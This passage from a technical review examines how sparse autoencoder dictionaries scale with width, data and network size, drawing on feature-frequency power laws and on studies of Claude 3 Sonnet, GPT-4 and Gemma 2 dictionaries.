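| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
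| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent for real text is about half that for the bigram model. Both have very unequal word frequencies, so something else must affect the exponent, perhaps the longer-range structure that a bigram model lacks. The data exponent is lower for the bigram model than for the random walks, as we would expect if unequal frequencies slow learning. But the bigram graph also has about six times as many nodes and 600 times as many connections as the larger random graph, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency.

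They also tried a graph of similar size to the main one in which a few nodes have many connections. Node frequencies then follow a power law, and the results were broadly similar. This control provides little evidence about the quantization model, because the frequencies fall with rank only as about k^(−0.5). That corresponds to α = −0.5, for which the model makes no prediction.

The random-walk result shows that a power-law loss can arise without a power law in the data. This is consistent with the derivations that start from power-law frequencies, which show only that such frequencies are sufficient for a power-law loss under their assumptions. The random walks gave exponents of about 0.7 to 1, so they do not explain the lower exponents of language models. Dębowski's limit would explain those exponents if text contains infinitely many independent facts with a small α, whereas a finite graph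 contains only finitely many.

The random-walk exponents may not be stable either. They depended on a careful search for good training settings, and most of the fits in the paper changed with the range of points included. Barkeshli and colleagues note that small models often fall short because training does not find the good solutions they are able to represent. A better optimizer might therefore change the parameter exponent or even remove the power law in model size. They also suggest that power laws may develop in a network's internal activations when the data contain none. The frequencies of the features that the network represents could then follow a power law too.

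## Which features a sparse dictionary learns as it widens

The frequency argument can also apply to a sparse autoencoder, where the network under study stays fixed and only the dictionary grows. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) asks how the best dictionary would divide its atoms among features of unequal frequency. In the simplest case, its argument has the same form as that of the quantization model, which Michaud had earlier introduced with other colleagues.

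### One atom for each feature

Suppose that the k-th most common feature has a fixed direction and is present in a fraction p_k of activations, always with a strength of one. The dictionary's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty on the coefficients. A feature without an atom adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. Giving it an atom removes the error and adds only the penalty, λ. A second atom for the same feature would gain nothing, so the best use of M atoms is to give one to each of the M most common features. The loss is then

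L(M) = λ·(p_1 + … + p_M) + (p_(M+1) + p_(M+2) + …).

This is the quantization model's loss formula, with atoms in place of learned quanta and with ℓ₀ = 1 and ℓ₁ = λ. So if p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), the reducible loss falls as M^(−α).

Each new atom covers a rarer feature than the last. With α = 0.35, a dictionary with ten times as many atoms reaches features that are 22 times rarer, but its reducible loss is only 2.2 times lower.

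Features are learned in order of frequency only if they are all equally strong. Leaving out a feature of strength v adds v² to the loss each time the feature occurs. If the sparsity penalty is small, a feature half as strong as another must therefore be about four times as common to be learned at the same dictionary width.

Michaud and colleagues also assume that each atom responds to only one feature and that different features lie at right angles. They make both assumptions for convenience, although the second conflicts with superposition. Their result describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

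### Concepts and their frequency in text

Early evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on activations from the model's middle layer. To check whether a dictionary had an atom for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase ending in that concept and took the five atoms that activated most on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each atom, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept.

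Chemical elements that occur often in the training text almost always had an atom, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The pattern was similar for cities, animals and foods (100 to 200 concepts in each category). Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found atoms for only about 60% of them.

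They also estimated how common a concept must be to have a 50% chance of getting its own atom. This threshold was slightly below 1/M, where M is the number of live atoms. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the atoms in the three dictionaries were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live atoms. When they multiplied the concept frequencies by the number of live atoms, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live atoms.

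With one atom per feature, the threshold should fall as M^(−(1+α)). A threshold proportional to 1/M therefore corresponds to an α close to zero, as in Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues mention this connection as speculation. However, the number of live atoms varies only about 11-fold across the three dictionaries, so an α of 0.083 would shift the rescaled curves apart by a factor of only 1.2, and an α of 0.35 by a factor of 2.3. The curves nearly coincide, which makes 0.35 less likely but can hardly rule out 0.083.

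The count of live atoms is uncertain at the largest size. An atom that is active on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of being inactive throughout a 10-million-token sample, so the test for dead atoms would misclassify many atoms near the threshold.

The threshold also differs from the frequency at which atoms are active. Templeton and colleagues measured a concept's frequency by searching for its name with a space on either side, but an atom may also respond to descriptions of the concept or to its name in another language. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token, so the average live atom in the largest dictionary could be active as often as once in 40,000 tokens.

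The probability that a dictionary includes a feature rises gradually with the feature's frequency, along an S-shaped curve, while the one-atom-per-feature argument predicts a sharp cutoff. Errors in the word counts and differences in feature strength could both blur the cutoff. A combination of other atoms may also represent a concept that has no atom of its own. For example, atoms for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The loss from a missing atom can therefore be smaller than the argument assumes.

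The dictionaries were trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training text, so a concept common in one was probably common in the other. A common concept may therefore have an atom because it appeared often in the dictionary's training text, or because Sonnet had learned to represent it more clearly.

### Reconstruction error and width

The second early source of evidence is the reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest with 16 million atoms. Their TopK autoencoder keeps only the s largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active atoms directly and needs no penalty. For dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, they fitted the law

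error = A·M^(−a) + B,

where A, the exponent a and the floor B all depend on s. The exponent is a = 0.017 + 0.042·ln s. The error is relative to that of always predicting the average activation, which would score 1.

| Active atoms, s | Exponent, a | Increase in M that halves the reducible error | Floor, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 71 times | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 23 times | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 12 times | 0.16 |

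Adding the floor substantially improved the fit. With 32 active atoms and a width of 131,072, the floor is nearly half of the fitted error, so the total error's slope there is only about 0.085, roughly half the exponent.

If a were simply the tail parameter α, it could not depend on s, because allowing more atoms to be active doesn't change how often GPT-4's features occur. The dependence may arise because an atom for a rare feature is useful only if it ranks among the s strongest when the feature occurs. A small s would then reduce the benefit of adding atoms for rare features. The type of autoencoder also matters, since Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active atoms, error fell more steeply with width for TopK than for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder.

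Dictionaries for a very different kind of data gave similar exponents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used embeddings that each represent a whole abstract as a single vector. With 16 active atoms, it reports exponents of 0.12 for astronomy abstracts and 0.13 for computer science abstracts. The formula for GPT-4 also gives 0.13 at s = 16. The two fits treat the floor differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the exponent depends more on the autoencoder than on how often features occur.

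Gao and colleagues warn against using reconstruction error to compare the quality of dictionaries of different widths. The choice of which atoms are active carries information, and doubling M adds about one bit for each active atom. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active atom could have an atom at every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly without identifying any features. A falling error therefore does not prove that the dictionary is finding rarer features.

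### Splitting a feature and tiling a circle

Extra atoms can also subdivide what a smaller dictionary already covers, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one atom for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two related atoms in the 4-million-atom dictionary, and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake atoms with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so some of their extra atoms covered something new.

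The sparsity penalty can encourage splitting even when a specific feature always occurs with a general one. Suppose an activation contains a San Francisco feature and an Alcatraz feature, each of strength one and at right angles to the other. If each feature has its own atom, the penalty is 2λ. A single atom pointing halfway between them reconstructs the sum with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If Alcatraz is mentioned often enough, adding such an atom can lower the dictionary's loss.

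A dictionary has more ways to subdivide a feature that forms a manifold. Cyclic concepts such as the days of the week can form a circle in the activations. In a toy experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle of radius one. Four atoms, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every point, but most points need two of them at once. The sum of the two coefficients averages 4/π, so the penalty averages about 1.27λ.

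With many atoms spaced around the circle, almost every point lies close to some atom's direction, and the penalty approaches λ. The dictionary tiles the circle this way because doing so lowers the loss by up to about a fifth, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of atoms. In eight dimensions, atoms along the axes have an average penalty of about 2.3λ on points of a sphere, so tiling can reduce the penalty more there, but covering the sphere takes many more atoms.

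Tiling is much harder if the feature also varies in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the points lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2 units from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. A second type of autoencoder, JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, gave the same result.

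A possible reason is that a ReLU atom can cover only a short arc if its input must exceed a threshold, and the width of that arc then varies with distance from the origin. An atom that is active within 20 degrees of its direction at distance 1 is active within 62 degrees at distance 2 and never active at distance 0.5. Atoms along the axes need no threshold and work equally well at every distance.

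### How many features get an atom

Where tiling does work, the dictionary must decide between a new feature and a finer division of a common one. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when the dictionary gives it n atoms. Brill's allocation rule then applies, with atoms as the capacity. The discovery count is k*, the rank of the last feature to receive an atom, and it follows one of two laws:

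k* ∝ M if α < β, and k* ∝ M^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β < α.

In the first case, a wider dictionary keeps learning new features at a steady but possibly low rate. For very large M, the number of features learned is at most (β−α)/(1+β) times the number of atoms. This fraction is about a third when α = 0.35 and β = 1, and it shrinks towards zero as β approaches α. The dictionary returns to one atom per feature only when β is very large.

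In the second case, common features take up a growing share of the atoms. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many atoms learns only five times as many features. A dictionary with 100 million atoms would learn between 100,000 and 200,000 features, depending on where the list ends.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's atoms. Michaud and colleagues simulated a list of features with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed exactly one atom. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million atoms all went to the manifold.

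Comparing the gains from one more atom gives the same number. An extra atom on the manifold lowers the loss in proportion to β·n^(−(1+β)), where n is the number of atoms already there. An atom for the next undiscovered feature lowers it in proportion to (k*)^(−(1+α)). With β = 0.05, the gains are equal when n is about 97 million and k* about 2.9 million. Each of the manifold's atoms lowers the loss by almost nothing, but an atom for any missing feature would lower it even less because those features are so rare. Together, the missing features account for only about 0.04% of all feature occurrences.

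### The regime of real dictionaries

Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which are not known for any real network. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues first tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They ranked the atoms of two dictionaries by how often each was active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 for the dictionary with 16,000 atoms and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

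They conclude that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each atom matched one feature, but this appears to be a slip. They define α by p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), so the slopes are −(1+α) and α would lie between −0.43 and −0.26. An α of 0.5 would probably be above β, which would put the dictionaries in the regime where common features absorb most atoms. The discovery count would instead grow in proportion to M if α were negative, because α would then be below any positive β.

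The slopes are poor evidence for either value, because tiling changes them. If 100 atoms evenly split the occurrences of a feature present on 10% of tokens, the ranking contains 100 atoms with a frequency of 0.1% instead of one with a frequency of 10%. This flattens the top of the curve. Atoms that merge several features distort it in other ways.

The appendix also takes α from the scaling exponents of language models, 0.07 and 0.34, assuming that an atom's features are the network's quanta. The toy experiments on hollow spheres gave a β of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. Both estimates of α are above this β. With α = 0.07, the number of features discovered would grow almost in proportion to M, with an exponent of 0.98, but a million atoms would still cover fewer than 80,000 features.

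However, the value of 0.05 may be too low. The loss on a sphere includes the sparsity penalty, part of which remains no matter how many atoms there are, so the part of the loss that more atoms can remove must fall faster than the total. Michaud and colleagues consider the experiments with varying strength the best argument that manifolds do little harm, because strength varies in real networks. If those experiments are realistic, each manifold takes only a few atoms and the one-atom-per-feature argument is nearly right. They leave the question open, partly because real manifolds may bend through many more dimensions than the ones in their experiments.

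They also looked for tiling directly, by checking for atoms with neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, as atoms that tile a curve should have. In one Gemma 2 layer, only some dictionaries had atoms with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, and those dictionaries had only 10 to 100 such atoms each. In the dictionary they examined further, that neighbour was always dead. Many of the live atoms responded to single digits or letters, so the dictionary may have started to tile something and then stopped. In an image-recognition network, many more atoms had very similar neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

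This makes extensive tiling of circles and other low-dimensional shapes in Gemma unlikely. It is weaker evidence against tiling of shapes with more dimensions, because the atoms can be further apart. Ten thousand atoms placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions typically have a nearest neighbour about 20 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.94.

### Layers, curvature and the floor

The toy manifolds suggest that the shape of the activations affects how a dictionary scales. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometric Wall* with 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted Gao and colleagues' scaling law to each layer separately, whereas the original fit used a single layer of GPT-4.

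The exponents differ greatly between layers of the same network. They are high at the input, low in the middle and higher again about five-sixths of the way through, where they come within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value at the same relative depth. To explain the differences, Zaher and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations, which is the number of directions in which they vary locally, and their curvature, which is how far they depart from a flat surface as the neighbourhood grows.

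Layers with more curvature had lower exponents. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 87% of the variation in exponents between layers when each layer was predicted from a fit to the others. Curvature also predicted whole blocks of held-out layers better than any smooth function of depth. But most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to fit an error floor, so these exponents describe the total error.

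Each model has three layers with enough dictionary widths to fit a floor. In the smaller model, with 50 active atoms, the exponent in these layers ranges from 0.23 down to 0.12 without a floor, but only from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. So nearly all of the apparent difference in exponents comes from differences in the floor, which is higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension are higher. Six layers are too few to establish this pattern. The wider dictionaries were also trained less relative to their size, which could cause some flattening.

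In Gemma, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues separated them using 150 artificial manifolds. They trained dictionaries with 256 to 4,096 atoms on each. For manifolds of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature accounted for more of the variation in the widest dictionary's error, 51% compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The error fell with width even though each dataset was a single manifold rather than a long list of features with unequal frequencies.

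Zaher and colleagues explain the floor by curvature: s active atoms can only reproduce points in a flat space of s dimensions, and a curved surface bends away from any flat approximation. Consistent with this, flat artificial manifolds left almost no error. Gao and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that some of each activation is unstructured noise. Both explanations can be true. Zaher and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on pure noise, the width exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from the small language model GPT-2. Noise has no curvature but varies in every direction, so it corresponds to very high intrinsic dimension.

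Neither shows that the error would stay above zero at infinite width. Curvature leaves an error proportional to the square of the distance between a point and where the flat approximation touches the surface. This distance can shrink to zero as atoms fill the surface, which is what happens when a dictionary tiles a circle. Zaher and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the error would persist, but they leave the question open in their conclusion. The fitted floor may therefore be a part of the error that falls very slowly.

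### What the exponent reveals about the tail

If tiling matters, the exponent of the reducible loss is the smaller of α and β, as in Brill's model. A measured exponent would then be a lower limit on α, if strength does not depend on frequency. Given the exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 for the smaller Gemma model, α would be higher than all the estimates from fits to language-model losses on text.

But if rarer features are also weaker, the limit no longer holds, for the same reason as with unequal gains in the quantization model. If squared strength falls with rank as k^(−δ), an exponent of 0.4 could come from α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. Nobody has measured δ for the features of a language model. The exponent also depends on the number of active atoms and the type of autoencoder, so α cannot be inferred from it alone.

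Tiling similarly affects the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured, even though the threshold seems to be a more direct way to estimate α. When β is smaller than α, the discovery count grows as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the frequency of the last discovered feature falls as M^(−(1+β)). When α is smaller, this frequency falls as M^(−(1+α)). A threshold close to 1/M therefore implies only that the smaller of the two exponents is near zero. Either the features follow something like Zipf's law, or the dictionary uses most of its atoms for tiling.

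Counting the atoms assigned to one common feature as the dictionary grows might help distinguish these cases. If each feature gets one atom, the count stays at one. If β is smaller than α, the count grows in proportion to M, and if β is larger, it grows more slowly, as M^((1+α)/(1+β)). The number of San Francisco atoms went from 1 to 2 to 11 as the number of live atoms rose to 2.7 and then 11 times its initial value. This is nearly proportional, but Templeton and colleagues chose the example to illustrate splitting, so it may be unusual.

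The number of San Francisco atoms could also grow in proportion to M without any tiling. This would happen if a fixed share of all features concerned San Francisco, including features for its landmarks and districts, and the dictionary learned more of them as it widened. To distinguish this from tiling, researchers would have to decide whether an atom for Alcatraz represents a separate feature or a piece of a larger one. That decision also changes the frequencies used to calculate α.

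## Rare atoms in larger models and larger datasets

Widening a dictionary helps with a rare feature only if the feature occurs in the training data. The probability that a feature of frequency p never occurs in T activations is

(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT).

A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of a billion tokens. This limit applies to every method that learns from activations alone, however wide the dictionary. The formula also understates the problem, because it treats tokens as independent. Real features occur in bursts. For example, a passage about Alcatraz may activate the same feature many times, while most other passages never activate it. If occurrences come in groups of ten, the chance of missing the feature rises from 37% to about 90%.

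Repeated passes over the same text do not help a dictionary learn a feature that the text lacks. Gao and colleagues trained some of their comparison dictionaries for GPT-2 on eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. A feature that occurs on average once in ten billion tokens has about an even chance of never appearing in that text, however many passes are made.

### Tokens needed for a million features

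One occurrence is probably not enough to learn a direction. Suppose that a dictionary needs τ occurrences of a feature, as a network does of a quantum. To learn the M most common features, it needs enough data for the M-th to occur τ times:

T ≈ τ/p_M = (τ/p_1)·M^(1+α).

The relation between the number of features and the tokens needed to learn them is inferred from the frequency model, not measured. With p_1 = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, learning a million features takes about 10^13 tokens if α = 0.5, but only about 4×10^10 if α = 0.1. Learning ten times as many features takes 32 times as many tokens in the first case and 13 times as many in the second. The value of τ is close to the 800 examples that networks needed for each subtask in the parity experiments of Nam and colleagues.

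Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million atoms, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. By this estimate, that is enough data for about a million features if α = 0.1 and 25,000 if α = 0.5. In either case, most of the atoms would have had too little data, yet 93% of all the atoms were active at least once in 10 million tokens.

The choice of p_1 may explain much of this mismatch. With p_1 = 0.1, the frequencies add up to about 1.1 features per token for α = 0.1 and 0.26 for α = 0.5, whereas real dictionaries use dozens or hundreds of atoms per token. Scaling up all the frequencies to match would push the highest ones above one, which is impossible, so the frequencies of the most common features must fall off more slowly than a power law. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) generates artificial data with frequencies capped at one, p_k = min(1, C·k^(−(1+α))), and an average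 of about 60 active features per sample.

If frequencies are capped at one and an average of 100 features are active, the frequency starts to fall below one at rank k₀ = 100·α/(1+α), and the data requirement becomes T ≈ τ·(M/k₀)^(1+α). The table compares the data requirements with and without the cap for τ = 1,000.

| α | A million features, p_1 = 0.1 | A million features, 100 per token | 16 million features, 100 per token |
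|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4×10^10 tokens | 4×10^8 tokens | 7×10^9 tokens |
| 0.35 | 1×10^12 tokens | 2×10^9 tokens | 7×10^10 tokens |
| 0.5 | 1×10^13 tokens | 5×10^9 tokens | 3×10^11 tokens |

The exponent 1+α is the same in both versions, but the number of tokens needed for a million features differs by a factor of 100 to 2,000. In the capped version, 40 billion tokens are more than enough for 16 million features if α = 0.1, but too few by a factor of about eight if α = 0.5. So whether the GPT-4 dictionary had too little data depends on α, τ and how many features are active at once, none of which is known for GPT-4.

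### Error that converges before the rare atoms do

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens a dictionary needs before its reconstruction error stops falling. For a dictionary of M atoms, this number grew approximately as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. A hundred times as many atoms would therefore take about 20 times as many tokens. The frequency model requires 160 times as many for α = 0.1 and 500 times as many for α = 0.35.

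Gao and colleagues point out that the measured trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each atom would approach zero. With s atoms active on each token, an average atom is active s·T/M times during training. If T grows as M^0.65, this average falls by more than half with each tenfold increase in M, and the rarest atoms are active far less often than the average.

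The average error can level off while many rare atoms are still poorly trained, because rare atoms contribute so little to the error. If α = 0.35, the features ranked between one million and ten million account for only about 0.4% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary with ten million atoms could lack nine tenths of its features and have almost the same error as a complete one. If α = 0.1, these features account for 5% of occurrences, and their absence would be easier to notice.

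The exponents 0.6 and 0.65 may also reflect the optimizer more than the data. The largest learning rate that Gao and colleagues could use without making training diverge fell as 1/√M. If each atom has to move a fixed distance to reach its final direction, the smaller steps alone would make training time grow as √M. Gao and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train the 16-million-atom dictionary to convergence.

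### Dead atoms and the cure for them

An atom can also fail more obviously, by ceasing to activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of atoms died this way without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, mainly with two changes. First, they initialized each atom's encoder weights, which determine when it is active, parallel to the direction the atom adds to the reconstruction. Second, they added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead atoms that respond most strongly, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct what the live atoms miss.

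Dead atoms are therefore partly a training failure, and their number is not a measure of how many features the data contain. The problem is also milder in small dictionaries. For embeddings of scientific abstracts, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports dead atoms only when 16 atoms were active per embedding, and all of the dead atoms had become active again by the end of training.

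The auxiliary loss may interfere with the rarest features. It treats an atom as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. An atom that correctly represents a feature with a frequency of 10^(−8) has a 90% chance of staying inactive that long, and the auxiliary loss can then pull it towards other errors. Gao and colleagues therefore describe 10^(−7) as in some sense the minimum frequency, although the small weight they give the auxiliary loss may allow lower ones. A feature with a frequency of 10^(−8) occurs about 400 times in 40 billion tokens, so the 10-million-token threshold could prevent a dictionary from learning a feature even when the data are sufficient.

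Measuring the frequencies of such atoms is hard too. Gao and colleagues counted activations over 15 million tokens, in which an atom with a frequency of 10^(−7) is active 1.5 times on average and not at all in 22% of cases. The low end of a histogram of these frequencies is therefore mostly counting noise. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner and colleagues describe a similar shortage at Anthropic. To check how reliably certain atoms respond to their concepts, a researcher filtered 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens (about 20 million tokens in all) for each concept, and still found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge.

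Undertrained atoms are harder to detect than dead ones because they are active and may look useful. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations even when their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. So a good score on these evaluations does not show that training has found the right directions.

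### Tests with known features

Artificial data avoid this difficulty because the experimenter knows every feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a collection of such data for testing dictionaries, gives its features Zipf-like frequencies by default. It warns that very rare features are hard to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. It also lets each feature vary in strength.

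Dictionaries can also miss features that are not especially rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each sample combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the dictionaries also had 3,200 atoms. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in the constant setting, one of the two data regimes.

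An average feature in that test occurs in one in 160 samples, so rarity cannot be the main reason for such a widespread failure. Crowding is a more plausible explanation. With 20 features of strength one active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one of them is typically about 0.44. More data would not necessarily help a dictionary that has learned the wrong directions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets up a test closer to the frequency argument. The test is whether TopK dictionaries show "prefix recovery", meaning they learn the most common features down to some rank. In the simpler data, each sample contains exactly eight of 4,096 features, and feature frequencies follow a power law. In a second version, features are grouped into families of one parent and two children, and a family counts as recovered only if the dictionary has a separate atom for each member.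 This criterion would help distinguish learning a new feature from splitting an old one.

Even there, the rarest feature is fairly common, occurring in about one sample in 4,000 if the weights follow Zipf's law. Tests of this size can show whether dictionaries learn features in order of frequency, but a feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens is 25,000 times rarer.

### What a larger network adds

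The estimates so far hold the network fixed. In 2026, Michaud described three ways a network's features might change as it grows. It may add ever rarer features, replace existing features without increasing their number, or add features that it uses frequently but are hard for smaller networks to learn.

The first possibility follows from the quantization model if features correspond to quanta. A network with ten times as many parameters then has ten times as many features, and a dictionary that covers the same share of them needs ten times as many atoms and 10^(1+α) times as many tokens. The network's own training data must also grow by a factor of 10^(1+α) for it to learn those features. The dictionary therefore needs a fixed multiple of the network's training data, equal to the dictionary's threshold τ divided by the network's.

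An ordinary encoder compares each token's activation with every atom, so the dictionary needs compute proportional to the product of the number of atoms, the activation width and the number of tokens. Training the network takes compute roughly proportional to the product of its parameters and its tokens. If the number of atoms grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the dictionary's compute relative to the network's grows in proportion to the width.

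If a larger network only replaces its features with new ones that have similar frequencies, researchers don't need more atoms or tokens. They would still have to train a new dictionary, because the old atoms would describe features the network no longer has.

The third possibility also requires little data. Suppose that every added feature has a frequency of at least q. A dictionary then needs only τ/q tokens for the rarest of them. If the larger network has E more features active on an average token, there can be at most E/q new features. With q = 1/10,000, E = 100 and τ = 1,000, the dictionary needs at most a million extra atoms, and each new feature appears often enough in only 10 million tokens. A feature that is hard for the network to compute, for instance because it depends on several earlier skills, may still be easy for a dictionary to find once the network represents it along a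 fixed direction.

### Dictionary error as the network grows

Gao and colleagues compared networks of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They trained dictionaries with 32 active atoms on a layer five-sixths of the way through each network. Larger networks needed more atoms to reach the same relative error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Ever rarer features would produce both results. If the network has K equally strong features and the dictionary has learned the M most common, the remaining error is proportional to M^(−α) − K^(−α). The local exponent is

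α / (1 − (M/K)^α).

With α = 0.35 and 100,000 atoms, the dictionary's error falls as atoms are added with a local power-law exponent of 0.63 for a network with a million features and 0.38 for one with a hundred million. The larger network has a longer tail of rare features, so the error is higher and falls more slowly.

Frequently used new features could explain the same results. If more features are active on each token, a dictionary limited to 32 atoms per token must leave more out, and in the formula for GPT-4, fewer active atoms give a lower exponent. Simply replacing old features with new ones fits the results less well, because the error should stay the same if the new features match the old in number, strength and frequency. However, the error could change if the new features had more complicated shapes or the larger activations contained more noise.

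Counting the features active on each token would help distinguish the first and third possibilities. Going from one million to ten million features along the same power law raises the average number of active features by only 0.4% if α = 0.35 and by about 6% if α = 0.1. Adding many frequent features would raise it much more. The counts would have to come from dictionaries of comparable quality, because a TopK dictionary fixes the number of active atoms in advance.

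Comparing networks at a single depth can also be misleading. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries that Zaher and colleagues studied, the exponents varied with the geometry of the layer, so a change in the exponent with network size could come partly from a change in geometry.

The atoms from larger networks may also be harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues thought most atoms in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small made sense even on randomly chosen activations. In their GPT-4 dictionaries, a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not yet match a single clear meaning. They thought better methods, more atoms and more training tokens might solve this problem.

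### Features too rare to find

In a note in Circuits Updates, Chris Olah argues that most of a network's features may be too rare for dictionaries to find. Anthropic had trained a dictionary with about 13 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumes there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features in total. He also suggests that networks may have features for memorised passages, which could be even rarer and more numerous.

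Under the frequency model, a hundred times as many features would require 160 times as many tokens for α = 0.1 and 1,000 times as many for α = 0.5. If the number of atoms also grew a hundredfold, the compute required would rise by a factor of 16,000 to 100,000. Olah calls the unseen features a kind of "dark matter" and leaves open whether a much more efficient method could reduce the compute needed.

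His estimate assumes that knowing about a place requires a feature for that place. A network could instead combine features for San Francisco, coffee and parts of the shop's name, and retrieve the fact from its weights. It would then be able to recall far more facts than there are features in any one layer.

Researchers also use "dark matter" in a different sense, for the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Very rare features can be numerous and still account for little of this error. If all features are equally strong and orthogonal, those rarer than the ten-millionth most common account for about 19% of the squared activation when α = 0.1, but only 0.3% when α = 0.35. By comparison, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a relative error of about 31% for a dictionary with ten million atoms, 32 of them active. Rare features could therefore explain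 much of the error if α is near 0.1, but hardly any if α is near 0.35.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that linear functions of the original activation could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones.

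These results are hard to explain if all the error comes from very many unrelated rare features. A linear function has only as many output directions as the activation has dimensions, so it generally cannot separate millions of overlapping features. But it could predict errors along directions that vary on almost every token, or errors that grow with the activation. The difficult contexts also remain difficult as atoms are added, which suggests that their errors have a cause other than too few atoms.

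Neither finding rules out a contribution from rare features. A missing feature is linearly predictable if its direction barely overlaps with the others. Rare features may also cluster in the same specialised texts, which would then remain difficult at every dictionary width. Michaud and colleagues mention two possible reasons why dictionaries miss structure: some features are very rare, and assumptions about the shape of features are wrong. The two problems can reinforce each other, since tiling leaves fewer atoms for rare features.

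The unexplained part affects the network's predictions, whatever its cause. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-atom dictionary, the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary still scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this increase in loss with the much larger increase from setting the activations to zero.

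Michaud hopes, but has not shown, that the mechanisms that matter for safety are among the frequently used ones. If they are, data should not be the main obstacle, since a feature used on one token in 100,000 occurs 400,000 times in 40 billion tokens. But a mechanism that operates only in unusual situations would be rare in ordinary text, even if its effects were serious.

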